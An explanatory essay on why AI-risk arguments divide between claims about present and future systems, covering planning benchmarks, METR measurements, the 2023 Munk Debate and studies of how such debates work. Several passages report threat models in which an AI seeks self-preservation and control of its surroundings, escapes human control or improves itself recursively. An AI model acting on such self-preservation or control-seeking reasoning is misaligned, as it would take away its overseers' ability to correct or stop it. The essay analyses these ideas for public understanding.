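# Why arguments about AI risk split into talk of present systems and talk of future systems

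## Four different claims that are all called "AI risk"

"AI risk" is a loose term for the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) might do. The harms range from scams, bad medical advice and lost jobs to help for weapon builders and existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. Much of the public argument is about existential catastrophe. People who give it a high probability make up the concerned camp, and people who give it a low one are the sceptics. People within each camp still disagree about a great deal.

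Sceptics often argue from what current AI systems can and cannot do, and concerned people from what later systems may do. Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* describes "accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster, and "doomers", who fear where it leads, as people "talking about different things", and traces their mutual disdain to this. How far that explains the quarrel depends on what exactly each person is claiming. Four kinds of claim get mixed up:

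- A *present-systems claim* is about what AI systems that exist now can do or are doing. "Chatbots still make up facts" is one.
- A *projection* is about what AI systems will be able to do, or will cause, by some later time. "AI will do most office work by 2030" is one.
- A *danger claim* is about how much harm systems with a given ability would do if they existed. Someone can believe that superhuman AI would be deadly and also that nobody will build it this century.
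- A *policy claim* is about what people should do today, such as pass a law, fund research or leave things alone. It turns on costs and values as well as on forecasts.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat current abilities, abilities by 2030, risks and risk management separately in the second *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contributed. This separation is useful when discussing loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. They also wrote that progress up to 2030 might slow, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. A sceptic and a concerned person can both quote the report accurately if the sceptic cites the judgement about current systems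 and the concerned person cites the rest.

An older exchange went wrong because these claims were not kept separate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered this claim about danger with a projection, citing survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such systems any time soon. But Bostrom's argument never depended on an early date, as Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out at the time. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) think the two men actually disagreed about a policy question, whether work on the problem today is important and tractable. They partly blame the labels "near-term" and "long-term", which combine how advanced the AI is, how distant its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme. Neither label fits an algorithm already in use that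 can entrench an inequality for a very long time.

### "AI cannot plan"

In computer science, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, such as loading a package in Paris, driving it to London and unloading it. Several influential studies found that large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, could not do this reliably even on simple tasks.

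*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) repeated the test on newer models. The researchers wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition, so that the models could not have memorised the answers, and used a program to check every plan. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, added in a later revision, solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program. To see whether the models relied on familiar words, the researchers then replaced every meaningful name in the tasks with a random string. GPT-5's score fell to 152, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only to 231. The test accepted any valid plan, however long. Conventional programs still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan, and they use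 far less energy.

"AI cannot plan" was a fair present-systems claim for GPT-3.5 and a poor one three years later. Even when it was true, it implied nothing on its own about systems in 2026. To conclude that later models would not plan either, many sceptics added the assumption that language models only match patterns and that pattern matching cannot yield multi-step reasoning. An assumption that carries an argument from present systems to future ones is a linking premise. This one proved false, at least for the kind of planning in the competition.

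The newer result leaves just as much open. It shows that a model can route trucks, but it does not establish that the model could run a long campaign against human opposition, that it would try to, or that a government should restrict it, and each of those claims needs its own support.

People often leave such steps out. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, with the reasoning behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. In 76% of cases the speaker had left at least one premise unsaid. Speakers stated 95% of their forecasts outright but only about two-thirds of their causal claims. Listeners therefore tend to hear the forecast and have to guess the reason for it.

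### What AI systems can do in December 2026

The best AI systems can now finish software tasks that take a skilled person about a working week, and the length of task they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which reports on an update by the evaluator METR. They remain weaker on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI is already speeding up AI development. METR's study of the AI company Anthropic found that progress there was about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, mostly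 because of AI, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The "working week" is a time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It is the most quoted number in the debate and is easy to misread. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed it for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty climbs steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The full title of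 METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the statement that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

Another issue is construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability people think it measures. A model may pass every item on a coding benchmark and still be unable to do a software engineer's job, which includes working out what the customer wants. Someone can therefore accept every figure in METR's update but doubt that AI will soon replace engineers.

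### The trend continues, or the method has a ceiling

Arguments about AI's future rely mostly on two linking premises. One is that the trend will continue. Mowshowitz, a concerned writer, starts from the doubled rate of progress at Anthropic and notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, less than a year away, but also allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

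The other premise is that some way of building AI will stop improving before it reaches the ability in question. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a version of this premise in a 2025 interview that the newsletter Understanding AI reported. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which usually scores a long chain of reasoning only by whether the final answer is right. Karpathy thinks that people learn from the individual steps, and that human-level AI will need several more major changes to the algorithms. METR's finding about judgement fits this view, since reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. But a single measurement can't show whether AI's judgement will stop improving or is only behind and will catch up.

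The premises are also compatible with each other. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's picture of technology as a series of S-shaped curves. Each technology grows fast and levels off, then a successor takes over, so overall growth continues. If this picture is right, a sceptic who shows that today's method will level off has not shown that progress overall will, because the next method may continue it. A concerned person must also explain why a successor should arrive on time. The paper recounts that Bostrom made his own forecast depend on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but not certain.

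Both premises have been wrong before. AI systems passed the supposed limit on planning, and forecasts based on trend lines have also been wrong, sometimes because they were too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised a forecast above the long-run trend in January and found it much too conservative by March.

Arguments go wrong when people leave out a premise. "Today's systems cannot do it, so there is no danger" infers safety from a claim about present systems. It also needs a limit on what future systems will be able to do, and preferably a date until which that limit will hold. "Progress is fast, so catastrophe is likely" has a different gap. Fast progress is evidence that systems will become more able, but it does not by itself show that able systems would pursue harmful ends, or that people would fail to notice and stop them. Mowshowitz expects rapid self-improvement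 to go "quite poorly", and he may be right, but METR's measurements of speed are not evidence for this. His expectation rests on a separate argument about control.

### Why each side starts where it does

Researchers can examine present systems. If they give a model 360 tasks and count the results, a sceptic and a concerned person will get the same total. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, explains the preference for real capabilities and uses over imagined ones in much the same way. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing safeguards for an unknown kind of AI to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, said he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars.

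Long speculative arguments also have a poor history. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output to a general law of acceleration, and predicted that by 2025 technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Even a careful argument loses force with length. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has a chance of about one in three. (That arithmetic flatters the sceptic if there are several separate routes to the same disaster.)

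Concerned people start from the future because preparation takes time. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compare waiting for clear signs of danger to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning. Their survey is partisan and sorts sceptical arguments by the type of mistake they supposedly contain, but it includes a good answer to Ng. Nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are already spending heavily to make AI more capable. Some harms would also be hard or impossible to undo by the time they were obvious. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects for similar reasons to treating "speculative risk" as a lower priority.

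A sensible person could accept all of these reasons. Sceptics mostly worry that the evidence is weak, while concerned people mostly worry about the danger of waiting for better evidence. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which making rules too early may entrench measures that do not work and making them too late may leave society exposed.

The split between present and future is only a tendency. The writer Ed Zitron, who thinks AI companies cannot earn back their costs, expects OpenAI to collapse within a few years. The sceptic Gary Marcus cites a projected financial shortfall by 2030 alongside present-day errors. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology, whose writers expect AI to change society gradually, has deliberately moved away from covering present-day impacts. Conversely, Mowshowitz's alarm begins with a measurement of one company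 in October 2026, and Bengio and colleagues cite criminals who already use AI in cyberattacks.

### Finding where two people differ

A single probability of catastrophe can hide which claim people disagree about. Suppose the question is whether strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) will exist by 2040. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay written jointly by people from both camps, uses the term to mean AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, including learning and adapting to new situations, but faster and more cheaply. For simplicity, the three invented forecasters below all assume that AI causes no existential catastrophe without strong AGI, so the overall probability is the chance of strong AGI multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it comes.

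| Forecaster | Strong AGI by 2040 | Catastrophe, if it comes | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Sceptical about arrival | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Sceptical about danger | 50% | 2% | 1% |

The middle column of percentages gives conditional forecasts, which are probabilities for one event given that another happens. The two sceptics both give a final answer of 1%, but for different reasons. If strong AGI arrives, the arrival sceptic's forecast rises to 20%, the same as the concerned forecaster's, while the danger sceptic's rises only to 2%.

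A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. Whether strong AGI will arrive is a crux for the concerned forecaster and the arrival sceptic, but hardly one for the danger sceptic. Researchers measure this in two ways. The value of information is how much a person expects the answer to change their view. On average, that is ten percentage points for the concerned forecaster, about two for the arrival sceptic and one for the danger sceptic. The value of discrimination is how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people's views. The nine-point gap between the concerned forecaster and the arrival sceptic closes whichever way the question turns out. The concerned forecaster is also nine points from the danger sceptic, but that gap is equally likely to double or vanish. The expected narrowing is therefore zero, and these two would do better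 to argue about whether people could control such a system.

One way to look for cruxes is through adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree design or carry out a study together to find out why they disagree or who is right. Some of these studies recruit superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Most tournament questions resolve within a few years, so that record is weaker evidence that their forecasts about the end of the century are accurate.

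To settle a disagreement, a forecast also needs resolution criteria. These are written rules, with a date and a source, for deciding whether the forecast came true. Two people could argue indefinitely over "AI will be able to plan" because it has no such criteria. An example of a forecast that includes them is "By the end of 2026, a language model will solve more of these 360 tasks than the best conventional planner, according to a published test."

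## The 2023 Munk Debate and what podcast arguments show

On 22 June 2023, four prominent AI researchers in Toronto debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had helped lead a public call for a pause in AI development, spoke for the motion. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. Bengio and LeCun had both won the Turing Award for their work on machine learning, so one side's ignorance of the technology is unlikely to explain the split.

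The motion gives no date, probability or type of AI, so each speaker could choose which systems to talk about, and they chose differently. The best source for this in their own words is a set of interviews that The Hub, a Canadian news site, recorded just before the debate.

### Which systems each speaker meant

Tegmark talked about future systems. He thought people could lose control of any AI vastly smarter than themselves, and he described three ways this could end in extinction. An AI might pursue a goal that conflicts with human survival, much as people have wiped out species by clearing rainforest for money. A person who wants to kill as many people as possible might order an obedient AI to do it. Or companies, armies and governments that keep humans in charge might lose to rivals that hand decisions to machines, until humans are neither in control nor needed. He cited present systems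 mainly to show how fast AI was advancing. He said most AI researchers had recently thought mastery of language was decades away. He also said many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years, and those people turned out to be wrong.

Bengio separated present systems from future ones more clearly than anyone else. He did not think GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was dangerous by itself. It worked by something like intuition and could not deliberate before acting. Researchers might fix that in a few years or a few decades, and he wanted safety work to start either way, because societies act slowly, as they have on climate change. He expected future systems to be dangerous for two reasons. First, once powerful AI was easy to get, someone malicious or misguided would almost certainly misuse it. Second, an AI with nearly any goal would have a reason to preserve itself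 and control its surroundings, since it could not achieve the goal otherwise.

LeCun also talked about future systems, but about ones that would include a fix nobody had built. A week earlier he had called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. His interview with The Hub was much more qualified. He called the language models of the day "intrinsically unsafe" and said that they would still be unsafe if scaling them up produced human-level intelligence. He did not think it would, and he bet that they would disappear within five years and be replaced by more controllable systems. He had in mind a design he called objective-driven AI on stage, in which built-in objectives and safety constraints govern the system's behaviour, but he admitted to The Hub that "we don't know if it works".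 He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe in 2023 to asking for safe turbojets in 1930.

Mitchell started from present systems, which she said had no desires or agency of their own. She argued that stories to the contrary left out how much people were doing. For example, newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, but Mitchell said that a person had suggested hiring someone and typed everything in, and that GPT-4 could not reach the web. She used two premises to extend her argument to future systems. The first was that language models learn passively from text, so they miss what people learn by acting in the world. The second was that society has layers of institutions and technologies that protect it from sudden shocks. She would not guess what AI might be like in 500 years.

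Mitchell fits the familiar picture of a sceptic who argues from today's chatbots fairly well, but LeCun hardly fits it. LeCun had a lower opinion of those chatbots than Bengio did.

### The exchanges and the vote

The table below shows which systems the speakers had in mind on four points. It draws on the interviews and two accounts of the debate. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) is a summary by a supporter of the motion. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* is a machine-made summary of the recording that is useful for the order of events but often leaves out who was speaking.

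| Point in dispute | Bengio and Tegmark | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acting against people | Future systems | Future systems with controls yet to be invented | Present systems, which want nothing |
| AI misreading what people want | Future systems | Future systems, whose intelligence would generally do good | Future systems, which would have common sense |
| Terrorists using AI | Future systems | Future systems, with stronger AI on the defending side | Present technology and institutions |
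| Machines taking over human decisions | Future systems | Future systems that stay docile by design | Near-future systems, which will not be capable enough |

In some of these exchanges, the speakers are talking about different time frames. Tegmark gave no deadline when he warned about machines taking over decisions, while Mitchell told The Hub that AI would not become capable and autonomous enough in "any near future", so both could be right.

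The debaters were all discussing future systems when they talked about misread instructions, and they still disagreed. Mitchell called it a fallacy to imagine a machine that was smarter than people in every respect but lacked the common sense to see what they meant. In her view, such a machine, if told to fix climate change, would know not to do it by killing everyone. The usual reply is that an AI could understand what people want and not care. According to Video Highlight's summary, a speaker made a version of this reply in the discussion, saying that a more intelligent Hitler would have done more harm. A commenter on von Wendt's post still thought that Bengio and Tegmark had missed a chance to make the point directly to Mitchell.

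LeCun and Bengio also had a real disagreement about whether machines would try to dominate. LeCun said that humans want to dominate because evolution made them a social species with a hierarchy, that orangutans have no such desire, and that engineers would simply build machines without it. Bengio argued that self-preservation and control are useful steps towards almost any goal, so they could appear in a machine that neither evolved nor was designed to dominate. In 2023 neither man could settle the technical question of whether LeCun's objectives and constraints would prevent this, because the design did not exist.

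A comparison made on stage illustrates the three positions. The speakers are in a boat, and Bengio warns of a waterfall downstream. Mitchell doubts the waterfall exists. The third view, which is close to LeCun's, is that people will find a solution when they get nearer.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked for second votes by email. The first reported result was 61% to 39%, and the final one was 64% to 36%. LeCun and Mitchell won because the organisers award the debate to the side that gains support. Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but three points was only the net swing. If 20% of the audience had moved against the motion and 17% towards it, the totals would have been the same.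 It is unclear how many people answered the email, and a swing this small could easily come from who replied.

### Five ways of talking past each other

Soon after the debate, a commentator who sided with the motion listed five ways the speakers had talked past each other: they disagreed about whether to count future safety work, got sidetracked into arguing about dates and language models, traded insinuations, shifted from facts to policy, and argued over which problems deserve attention. The sceptics' own words support some of these points better than others.

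The point about safety work fits LeCun closely. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognise the threat so that they would deal with it, while LeCun assumed that the necessary safety work would be done. If AI could not be made safe, he told The Hub, "we're just not going to build it". The commentator thought this difference a small source of confusion, but LeCun's whole reassurance depended on that assumption. He could have agreed that unsafe human-level AI would be a threat and still have voted against the motion.

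Even with that cleared up, LeCun and Tegmark would still have disagreed about developers' incentives. LeCun thought developers had no incentive to build dangerous machines, citing the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which engineers abandoned for safety reasons. Tegmark thought commercial pressure had already outweighed caution. Companies had connected powerful AI to the internet and taught it to write code, though researchers had long advised against both.

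Arguments about dates caused confusion on both sides. A late arrival date for superhuman AI does not refute the motion, any more than it refuted Bostrom. Bengio made the same point before the debate, when he told The Hub that he would worry even if the technology were 20 years off. Forecasts of superhuman AI are also easily mistaken for estimates of its danger. This happened within days in a summary by von Wendt, who agreed with Bengio but at first recorded him as giving a 10 to 50% chance of existential catastrophe. A comment evidently written by Bengio explained that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop.

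Mitchell had a better reason for sticking to the near future than the commentator acknowledged. She thought nobody could say anything useful about AI in the distant future, so limiting the time frame was part of her argument. But she never said where the limit was, which weakens that argument. Governments plan roads and power stations thirty years or more ahead, and confidence about AI over thirty years needs much more support than confidence about the next five.

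Both sides hinted that their opponents had bad reasons for their views, which is not evidence about what AI will do. Mitchell told The Hub that it is "great marketing" to say your AI is powerful enough to destroy humanity. Tegmark complained of "denialism" and compared it to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which people refuse to believe in an approaching comet.

Tegmark and LeCun also slid from risk into policy. Tegmark moved from the danger of superhuman AI to arguing for a regulator like the one that approves medicines, and LeCun moved from the safety of AI to the benefits of open-source development. This misleads listeners, who start to treat "there is no existential threat" as "there should be no rules". But Mitchell rejected the motion and was still, in her words, "very optimistic" about governments' efforts to regulate AI.

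Mitchell argued on stage that talk of extinction draws attention away from disinformation, bias and other immediate harms. This argument about priorities can't show that the risk of extinction is small, and if the risk were large, it would deserve the attention.

The list leaves out what was probably Mitchell's main complaint, which was about evidence. In her opening statement she compared unfounded fears about AI to unfounded fears about vaccines, and wanted people to judge threats by scientific evidence and data. According to the summary on Chartable, a podcast commentary with David Foster sided with her and faulted Bengio for relying more on speculation about future technology than on evidence from current systems. Tegmark wanted anyone who called superhuman AI safe to bear the burden of proving it. Two people can agree on which systems they are discussing and still disagree about what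 evidence is needed and who must provide it. This is a serious problem for any attempt to settle the debate with evidence, because they would first have to agree on what evidence could count.

### What has happened to their claims

Some of the debate's statements about technology can now be checked against progress since 2023. LeCun said that the models of the day could neither reason nor plan, and expected a different kind of system to do so. But the models that solved most of Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks in 2025 and 2026 are still language models. His prediction that such models will disappear by June 2028 remains open, though he never said what would count as disappearing. Mitchell's correction of the CAPTCHA story was useful, but the limitation behind it has largely gone, since AI systems now use the web. Their web use is little evidence of whether they have desires, the other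 part of her description.

Bengio's claims about the technology have held up better, because models have largely gained the ability to deliberate that they lacked. They now work through long chains of reasoning before they answer. He still separates present from future systems, as does the *International AI Safety Report*, which he leads. This doesn't settle his disagreement with LeCun about whether people can control superhuman AI, because nobody has built it.

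LeCun took the same position in a later interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. He said that superintelligence would come gradually, that engineers would add guardrails along the way as they had with turbojets, and that good AI systems would stop rogue ones. Koçak and colleagues include that interview in their study, so it can be used to check whether the Munk Debate was typical.

### Sorting arguments from a podcast

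Koçak and colleagues used almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models first summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, then independently broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their versions and produced the final one. Each premise had to be one of five kinds. The Munk Debate supplies an example of each, though the classification here is only an illustration:

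- *Definitional*: losing control of our future for good counts as an existential catastrophe, even if people survive.
- *Current or past fact*: today's language models have no desires.
- *Forecast*: superhuman AI will arrive within 20 years.
- *Causal*: a machine with a goal will try to preserve itself, because it can't achieve the goal otherwise.
- *Evaluative*: immediate harms matter more than speculative ones.

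The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and used the models to check whether one person could hold both views. The models classified the views as incompatible in 82% of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk, 37% of the pairs on jobs, and 26% of the pairs on human relationships.

These figures count against the idea that the argument about extinction is mostly a misunderstanding, because people who sounded opposed on that subject usually did disagree. Misunderstanding is a much better explanation for arguments about AI companions, where an optimist may be saying that chatbots relieve loneliness and a pessimist that they are a poor substitute for friends, and both may be right.

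For the pairs that conflicted, the models looked for premises that could not both be true. They also excluded any disagreement that would disappear if the speakers resolved another one. The table shows the average breakdown of the basic disagreements that remained.

| Kind of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecast | 26% | 48% | 11% |
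| Current or past fact | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Evaluative | 11% | 7% | About a third |

Facts rank low in every column, even though speakers used them constantly. In the arguments about existential risk, facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the basic disagreements, while forecasts made up 11% of the premises and 26% of the disagreements. Optimists and pessimists largely agree about the present and differ over what comes next and why. Koçak and colleagues note that an adversarial collaboration between forecasters reached much the same conclusion.

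For example, the models found seven disagreements between LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. The models reduced these to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could undo the damage done by rogue ones, and whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second try. All three are about future systems, and the two men would answer them differently even if they agreed on every benchmark result.

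In the arguments about jobs and relationships, people disagree about other things. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They differ on whether the gains will spread, whether the job losses will correct themselves, and how urgently governments should act. In the study's example on relationships, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute the drop in loneliness that Eugenia Kuyda, founder of a chatbot companion company, says she has measured. He doubts that comfort from a machine can rival human company, and more measurements of loneliness would not change his view.

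When the researchers grouped arguments by mechanism, the two sceptical cases from the Munk Debate appeared in separate groups. Ten speakers argued, as Mitchell had, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Others argued, as LeCun had, that AI will lack dangerous drives because people design it.

The percentages should be read with some caution, because the thousands of pairs on existential risk come from just 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, all by people whom one host chose to interview. Most of the paired speakers never debated each other, and in a real conversation some of the clashes might disappear and new ones might arise. The models also had to guess the premises that speakers left unstated. Two doctoral students checked the extraction for thirty guests and accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation, but they checked the chains against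 the summaries, which models had also written. The finding that values matter more in the argument about relationships is not statistically significant.

Mitchell's complaint about evidence also does not fit properly into any of the five kinds of premise. The researchers acknowledge that their scheme does not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what justifies a belief, which they counted as evaluative. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar complaint on the podcast when he called existential risk arguments untestable, so this gap may matter for sceptics in particular. The method also covers only what people say in public, not whether it is true or whether it is what convinced them.

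### Whom a single session moves

A public discussion can change listeners' minds even when the speakers keep their own views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for about the last 13 minutes.

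About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. The main question was how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed largely without outside intervention. People answered by choosing one of seven probability ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

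The changes depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. An obvious explanation is that the others had already heard the arguments and made up their minds. The experts' fall comes from two people, so it may mean nothing.

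There are good reasons not to generalise from this survey. Soares was testing the effect of his own talk on people who had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title. He had no comparison group that heard a different talk or no talk. Some people may have raised their answers because they had just spent an hour hearing that they should, and a survey taken the same evening can't show whether the change lasted.

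The results are also hard to compare with those of the Munk Debate, where sceptics had equal time and the audience moved slightly the other way. The Munk audience voted yes or no, so the totals would not have shown someone going from 60% to 90% sure. The Harvard question was also a conditional forecast, so a person who trusts governments to step in could answer 70% and still vote against the Munk motion.

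Before the hour-long Harvard talk, people who knew a little about the subject and people who knew a lot gave similar estimates. Afterwards, those who knew a little gave higher estimates than those who knew a lot.

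## The quarrel over whether future risks distract from present harms

The quarrel had been running for weeks when Melanie Mitchell told the Munk audience that talk of extinction draws attention away from immediate harms. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, had published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed it.

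Critics answered within days. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who runs the Signal Foundation, gave a speech in Berlin on 5 June. *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized* (Meyer, 2023) reports that she suspected an attempt to divert attention from bias, disinformation and mass surveillance to threats that may never arrive. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, complained that month that a science-fiction story was keeping people from problems they could start on immediately. The journal *Nature* also published a critical editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

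Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and three co-authors had already made much the same complaint in March about an open letter that cited their work and asked for a pause in AI training. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The complaint is older than ChatGPT. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, calling superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

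Some critics also question motives. The *Nature* editorial said the image of an all-powerful machine suits technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* pointed out that Sam Altman signed the extinction statement soon after suggesting that European rules on present-day uses of AI might drive OpenAI out of Europe. But commercial interest does not lead all executives to emphasize future risks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) counts Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, among the critics.

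### The argument in three premises

Without the question of motives, the argument is simple:

1. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Attention to extinction displaces attention to present harms.
3. Present harms deserve priority.

If all three are true, people should talk less about extinction.

The fullest defence of the claim that future risks distract from present harms comes from four AI researchers, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics cannot study every danger, and people take cues from each other about what deserves notice. They compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but gets little funding because it is so unlikely. They also think that rules written with superintelligence in mind may fit other problems badly.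 For example, limits on publishing AI models might help stop a rogue system but make it harder to inspect models or prevent monopolies. They accept some research on existential risk and object only to making it a global priority.

Attention to extinction doesn't necessarily reduce attention to AI's present harms, even if people's attention is limited. A newspaper that prints more about extinction can take the space from football, climate change or facial recognition, and readers who start to worry about one danger of AI may become more alert to others. So the distraction argument depends on what people pay less attention to when they start to worry about extinction, which researchers can test.

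### What headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in the first half of 2024. One group saw no headlines. Each of the other groups saw five headlines with short opening texts, all about AI's threat to human existence, all about its immediate harms or all about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups.

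Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The existential headlines made people more worried about existential harm, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

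| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A distraction effect would show up as a negative number, and only one of the numbers is negative. That result narrowly misses statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi correct for the number of hypotheses they tested, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the effect on impact in that third study between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a small distraction effect on this measure is still possible, but a large one is unlikely. People also still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones after reading about the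 end of humanity.

The main limitation is that participants rated each danger on its own scale, so they could rate them all highly. They never had to divide a budget, a front page or a parliamentary session, which is where Richards and colleagues expect the displacement to happen. Reading five headlines once is also a weak substitute for years of coverage. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a reply from the concerned side, took the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

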